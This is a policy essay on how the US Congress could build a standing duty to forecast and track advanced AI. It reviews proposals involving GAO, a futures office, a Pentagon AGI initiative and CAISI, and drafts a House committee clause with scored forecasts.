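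The measure is also reaching its limit. METR says its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test has too few long tasks. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, the test can't show how much more it can do. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone must pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. Other tests have reached their limits too. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 the best score on a corrected version was 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A law that specified either test would already need amending. It would be better for the law to name a person who must choose the measures and replace them when they stop working.

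### How well have people forecast AI?

Forecasters have a poor record on AI, mostly because they underestimated its progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four standard tests by the following June. The forecasters expected the best model to get about 13 per cent of a set of competition maths problems right, but it got 50 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022). They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated progress in classifying images altered to fool a model.

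The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) similarly concluded that recent test results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These results concern tests, which are much easier to score than effects on jobs or national security. Someone who expected AI to change the economy slowly may still be right, even if their forecasts for the maths problems were badly wrong. If the errors have mostly been in one direction, a committee can allow for that by planning for the faster end of the experts' range, though the next error could go the other way.

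Forecasts of distant events are much less useful for this purpose because nobody can check them in time to learn from them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (2022) cited an estimate of a 50 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2055, and a survey that gave the same odds for human-level machine intelligence by 2060. It sensibly warned that Congress might have only a decade or two to prepare, but no committee could wait until 2055 to see how good the estimate was. If a committee made forecasts for the next 12 months, the chair who signed them would probably still be in office when they could be checked.

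### Triggers instead of dates

A legislature could reply that it doesn't need to predict dates. The imaginary transport committee could decide in 2026 to hold a hearing once driverless trucks carried 2 per cent of long-distance freight, whether that happened in 2028 or 2040. Members who disagreed about the future of trucking could still agree on this. They would only have to choose a few indicators, publish their values regularly and say in advance what they would do at each level.

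Measurement avoids many of the problems with forecasts, but somebody still has to decide what to measure. For example, the British commission that thought dust was the worst problem with motor cars would have measured dust and might have missed more serious harms.

The trigger level also has to leave enough time to act, so setting it requires a forecast. Suppose that AI would cause serious trouble once models could do tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work, and that Congress needed 18 months to pass a law. If the horizon doubled every four months, the committee would have to start when it reached about 7 hours. If it doubled every seven months, the committee could wait until 27 hours. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it tested in the spring of 2026. The committee should therefore have started already if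 the doubling time is four months, but it might still have some time if the doubling time is seven months.

Public indicators also lag because companies test and use new models internally before releasing them. So although triggers reduce how much a committee has to predict, it still has to estimate how fast each indicator will change over the next year or so. A good duty would require both triggers and forecasts of the indicators they are based on.

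### A study or a permanent team at GAO

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed that Congress direct GAO's science team to study the catastrophic risks of AI, including cyber-attacks, failures of critical infrastructure and AGI. It noted that in 2019 GAO had described AI with broad reasoning abilities as highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The proposal includes no deadline or funding amount, and no statute has ordered the study.

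A single study would also be out of date before GAO even started work on it. In 2019, a Senate aide working on facial recognition said GAO would need at least six to eight months to staff the study his office had requested, so he was doing his own research. If models' horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about three- or fourfold in that time.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would instead make GAO's science team permanent in law. Congress created the commission to study biotechnology and security, but the bill covers all emerging technology and lists AI among the fields in which GAO may hire experts. Any member of Congress could request the team's help, whereas only chairs and a few others could request OTA's. The team would have to scan for strategic trends in science and technology and report them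 to Congress. The bill would authorize $13.4 million a year for ten years and require GAO to evaluate the team a year before the authorization ran out.

The foresight duty is the weakest part of the draft. It doesn't say when or in what form the team must report on trends, and all the team's duties apply only as far as funding allows. At the start of each Congress, the team would have to notify every member and committee of subjects it might analyse for them. The Congressional Research Service has had a very similar duty since 1970, and committees came to largely ignore its lists.

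The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wrote in its fact sheet that the bill "would appropriate" the $13.4 million, but the text only authorizes it. The draft also authorizes the money until a date in subsection (h), which has no date; the correct one is in subsection (j). In July 2026 the commission was still looking for sponsors in both chambers.

### A Congressional Futures Office

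For their 2019 Harvard study, *The Congressional Futures Office*, Grant Tudor and Justin Warner interviewed more than 40 people, most of them current or former members and staff of Congress. They concluded that neither reopening OTA nor enlarging GAO's team would solve the problem they identified, Congress's limited capacity to absorb advice. They therefore proposed a new office that would work closely with members and staff, giving them quick technical analysis of draft bills and finding outside experts for them. It would employ fewer subject specialists than GAO does. A bipartisan joint committee would elect the director but, unlike OTA's board, could not veto individual projects.

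Tudor and Warner want the office to have a broad instruction to improve Congress's use of scientific knowledge, deliberately without a specified product or deadline, so that it can experiment. Their policy brief gives no cost and does not require anyone to reply to the office's work.

Tudor and Warner are probably right that members would value quick help with current bills more than long reports, and an office with many satisfied users would be harder to close than OTA was. But this help could take up all the office's time. They sort the work into jobs that members want done and jobs that would improve lawmaking but may not interest members, and advise using the popular jobs to win political cover for the rest. One aide told them he had spent time outside his normal duties studying an emerging technology that no other office seemed to be following, and that "it took too much from me". An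 office with "Futures" in its name should take on such work, but its broad instruction would not require it to.

Congress has not created the office. A related draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would give Congress a science and technology adviser. The Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser within 90 days for a renewable five-year term. The commission is also looking for sponsors for this draft.

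### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

The most detailed of these proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed in June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. It would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The officer would have to define tiers of AGI, run war games and other exercises about advanced AI, write crisis response plans, and report every year on how well the Pentagon was recruiting people for this work. Unlike section 1535, the amendment defines AGI. Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement.

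Within 180 days, the officer would have to send Congress measurable benchmarks for each duty. The proposal's best feature is that later reports from the secretary of defense would have to explain any benchmark the officer had missed and say what would be done about it. Few of the older foresight duties required anyone to explain a failure.

One weakness in the wording is that the officer would write the benchmarks and could choose easy ones. Another is that a late first report would delay the rest. The first would be due 180 days after enactment, but the next would be due 180 days after the Pentagon submitted the first. If the first report came a year late, all the later ones would move back a year, and if it never came, the later ones would never fall due. Setting calendar dates for the reports would fix this. The amendment also specifies no amount of funding, though it would require at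 least half of the initiative's technical staff to have graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field.

An amendment filed with the Rules Committee gets a vote in the House only if the committee allows it. Basumallik and colleagues surveyed the AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts in July. They mention measures on adversaries' AI and autonomous weapons but no AGI initiative. The House passed its bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On November 17 the two chambers had still not agreed on a final text, and Legal 500 described the bill's future as uncertain. If they don't finish before January 3, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

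### A quarterly report on AI

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, to be responsible for anticipating advanced AI. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes that Congress order CAISI to report every quarter on AI development and competition with other countries. The report, with a classified annex, would go to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of several congressional committees. AI companies could voluntarily send CAISI confidential reports on where they expect the technology to go.

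Three months is the best reporting interval in any of these proposals. Horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 between reports if the four-month trend holds. Mahmood also proposes a realistic budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. The center has 20 to 30 full-time staff and no regular annual funding, and has received about $30 million since it was founded in 2024.

Mahmood argues that a small office could have foreseen today's shortage of electricity for AI years ago by following trends in computing power. "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future", he writes. That is plausible, but it is easy to pick out in hindsight the trends that continued. If the office had published its forecasts with probabilities, readers could have seen how many other trends it had expected to continue. Mahmood doesn't ask for this, or for a reply from the recipients of the office's reports. Congress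 has not enacted the plan.

Part of such a duty overlaps with H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. The bill would put CAISI into law, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The center's activities "may include" evaluating what AI can and cannot do over time, which would help a forecaster but is optional and does not require a forecast. The bill's table of contents lists no foresight duty. The nearest items are an AI Workforce Research Hub and some reports by GAO.

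The bill went to seven House committees and will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it. Lieu could reintroduce it in a House with more than 250 Democrats. He has promised public hearings on AI and legislation with "reasonable guardrails", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). That would be a good opportunity to add a foresight duty.

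| Proposal | Owner | Product | Deadline | Money | Required response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO study of AI risks | GAO's science team | One assessment | None | None named | None | No statute orders it |
| Tech FUTURES Act | GAO's science team | Horizon scanning, in no set form | None for the scanning | $13.4 million a year authorized | None | Draft seeking sponsors, July 2026 |
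| Congressional Futures Office | Director of a new office | Left to the director | None | None named | None | Proposed in 2019, not created |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Secretary of defense and the Pentagon's AI officer | Benchmarks, reports and briefings | 180 days, then yearly | None named | The Pentagon must explain missed benchmarks | Filed in June 2026; final defence bill unsettled |
| America First Policy Institute plan | CAISI | Report with classified annex | Every three months | $50–100 million a year | None | Published in March 2026, not enacted |
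| H.R. 8516 | CAISI | Optional evaluations of AI | None for the evaluations | Depends on later appropriations | None | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |

### A clause for one House committee

All these proposals put the work on an agency or a support office, so lawmakers would receive more reports but have no duty of their own. A duty on a House committee would fill that gap, and the House can impose one when it adopts its rules. Members had a chance to suggest changes on September 2, at the House Rules Committee's *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026). On November 5, organizations from across the political spectrum sent the House an open letter on reforms, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges House to Adopt Institutional Reforms in the 120th Congress* (2026).

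The clause could read:

1. *By March 1 and September 1 of each year, the chair of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology shall file with the Clerk, for publication, a statement on advanced artificial intelligence.*
2. *Each statement shall give the current value of at least three indicators, and the level at which each will require action.*
3. *Each March statement shall also contain five forecasts for the next 11 months, each with a probability and the public source that will settle it. The ranking minority member shall choose two of the five questions. From 2028, the statement shall score the previous year's forecasts.*
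4. *Within 45 days after an indicator reaches its level, the committee shall hold a hearing on it, or the chair shall file reasons for not holding one.*
5. *If anything due under this clause is late, the Clerk shall list it publicly as overdue until someone files it. If a statement is late, the ranking minority member may file one in its place.*
6. *The House shall not consider a resolution to fund the committee's expenses until the first statement of that Congress has been filed.*

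The clause does not define AGI because each forecast would define its own terms. It applies to one committee so that a chair who ignores it will stand out. It uses fixed calendar dates so that a late statement would not delay the next one. The penalty in the last paragraph revives the one the House once attached to oversight plans. The list of overdue items copies the British league table, which helped for a while.

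The committee's staff could ask GAO's science team for help with the indicators and the Congressional Research Service for a list of published forecasts, but the chair would still have to sign the statement.

### The clause in 2027

In a hypothetical first year, the chair picks three indicators. They are the length of software task the best public model can do, the share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI, and whether any AI company says a model has trained its successor without human direction. The chair sets the action level for the share of firms at 25 per cent.

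| Date | What is due | Who files it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Indicators, action levels and five forecasts | The chair, with two questions from the ranking minority member | The House cannot take up the committee's funding; the Clerk lists the statement as overdue |
| July 25 | A hearing or written reasons, because the share of firms reached 25 per cent on June 10 | The committee or the chair | The Clerk lists it as overdue |
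| September 1 | New values for the indicators | The chair | The Clerk lists it; the ranking minority member may file a statement |
| March 1, 2028 | A new statement, with scores for the 2027 forecasts | The chair | The same as in September |

The chair files the statement on February 26 because the committee needs its funding. In July the chair decides against a hearing, since another committee has just held one on AI in the workplace, and files a one-page explanation. In September the staff are busy with a spending bill and miss the deadline. The Clerk lists the statement as overdue the next day. On September 20 the ranking member files one and says in a press release that the majority has stopped paying attention. The chair files a statement eight days later, four weeks after the deadline.

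The staff score the forecasts the following March. For each one, they subtract the probability, written as a decimal, from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, then square the result. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast (invented) | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 per cent of firms report using AI | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A public test shows a time horizon of over 40 hours | 60% | No | 0.36 |
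| The Pentagon publishes its report under section 1535 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Congress requires AI companies to report serious incidents | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A company says a model trained its successor without human direction | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The committee's average score is 0.15, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question, but five forecasts are too few to show skill. After six years it would have 30, enough for members to begin judging its skill. The 60 per cent forecast could also have failed because the testers ran out of long tasks, in which case the committee would need a better indicator.

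A majority can waive the clause's funding penalty at any time, and the House repealed the old penalty after four years. In practice the penalty would apply only to the first statement in each Congress, because the House usually funds its committees for two years at a time. After that, the chair would face only publicity and the risk of the minority speaking for the committee. The clause would not make members read the statement, although the hearings would require some of them to discuss it.

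### Would it only produce paper?

Some compliance would be only on paper, as Basumallik and colleagues fear will happen with the Pentagon's committee. A chair could forecast a 99 per cent chance that companies will release new models and earn an excellent score. The best protection is to let the minority choose two of the five questions, because it would want to ask awkward ones. Scoring the forecasts also makes it harder for the committee to reuse last year's text. But the clause can't make a committee think hard, so it should be short enough that lazy compliance wastes little time.

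Fear of embarrassment might be a bigger problem. A chair who wrote that there was a 30 per cent chance of serious AI-related job losses within a year would give opponents material for an advertisement, and a chair who wrote 3 per cent could look foolish later. Chairs would therefore have a reason to ask about dull subjects or keep their numbers close to everybody else's. The House could let the chair publish the median of several outside forecasts, name the forecasters, and add comments. The chair would be less personally responsible for the forecast, but the committee would still have a number to check.

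### Who supplies the information?

AI companies know more than anybody else about the next models, and they have the most to gain from influencing what Congress believes. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Not all of this lobbying concerned AI. Congressional staff rely on company briefings when they have no independent source, and some fellowships that place technical experts in Congress have drawn criticism for their links to the industry.

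Two of the proposals would increase this dependence. Mahmood's quarterly reports would draw partly on confidential company forecasts, which outsiders couldn't check. Harrigan's amendment would send Pentagon staff to AI companies for at least 90 days at a time to keep their knowledge up to date. Both ideas are reasonable, because an office that never talked to the companies would know much less, but either could leave the government repeating what the companies told it.

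Organizations other than companies are interested parties too. The Foundation for American Innovation advised GAO to study the work of four named research groups, all from the AI safety and forecasting community. They were a sensible choice in 2022, but a law that named them would now be out of date, because one, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

The House could require the committee to name the source of each forecast and say whether that source has money at stake. Scoring forecasts against what happened would help more. If a company told the committee every year that its products would create more jobs than they destroyed, members would have a record of how often it had been right. A company could still avoid being scored by making vague forecasts, so the committee should publish only forecasts specific enough to score.

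### Do existing bodies already do this?

GAO, the Congressional Research Service, CAISI, the Pentagon's committee and the White House task force all do some work on the future of AI, or are supposed to. If Congress also passed the two biotechnology commission drafts, it would have a permanent science team and a separate adviser's office. The adviser and deputy would come from the research service and GAO's team, so each would lose a senior person. GAO's team has grown to more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar, now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that it is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace OTA. Zach Graves estimates that a new OTA would cost about $100 million a year. Because GAO's team already exists, adding an AI report with a due date to its duties would probably be better value than a new office.

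This objection is weaker against the House clause, because the clause creates no new body and requires a record of what a committee of lawmakers expects, which nobody now produces. Two separate forecasts of the same event are also useful, because members can compare them and ask why they differ.

The main burden would be on staff time. The staffs of the House and Senate science committees each shrank by 42 per cent between 1985 and 2015, according to Tudor and Warner, so even a short statement would displace other work. The House could offset this by dropping another duty. The obvious one is the 1974 duty to study "future research and forecasting", at least for the Science Committee's work on AI, because a committee that filed these statements would be doing more than that rule has required since 1999.
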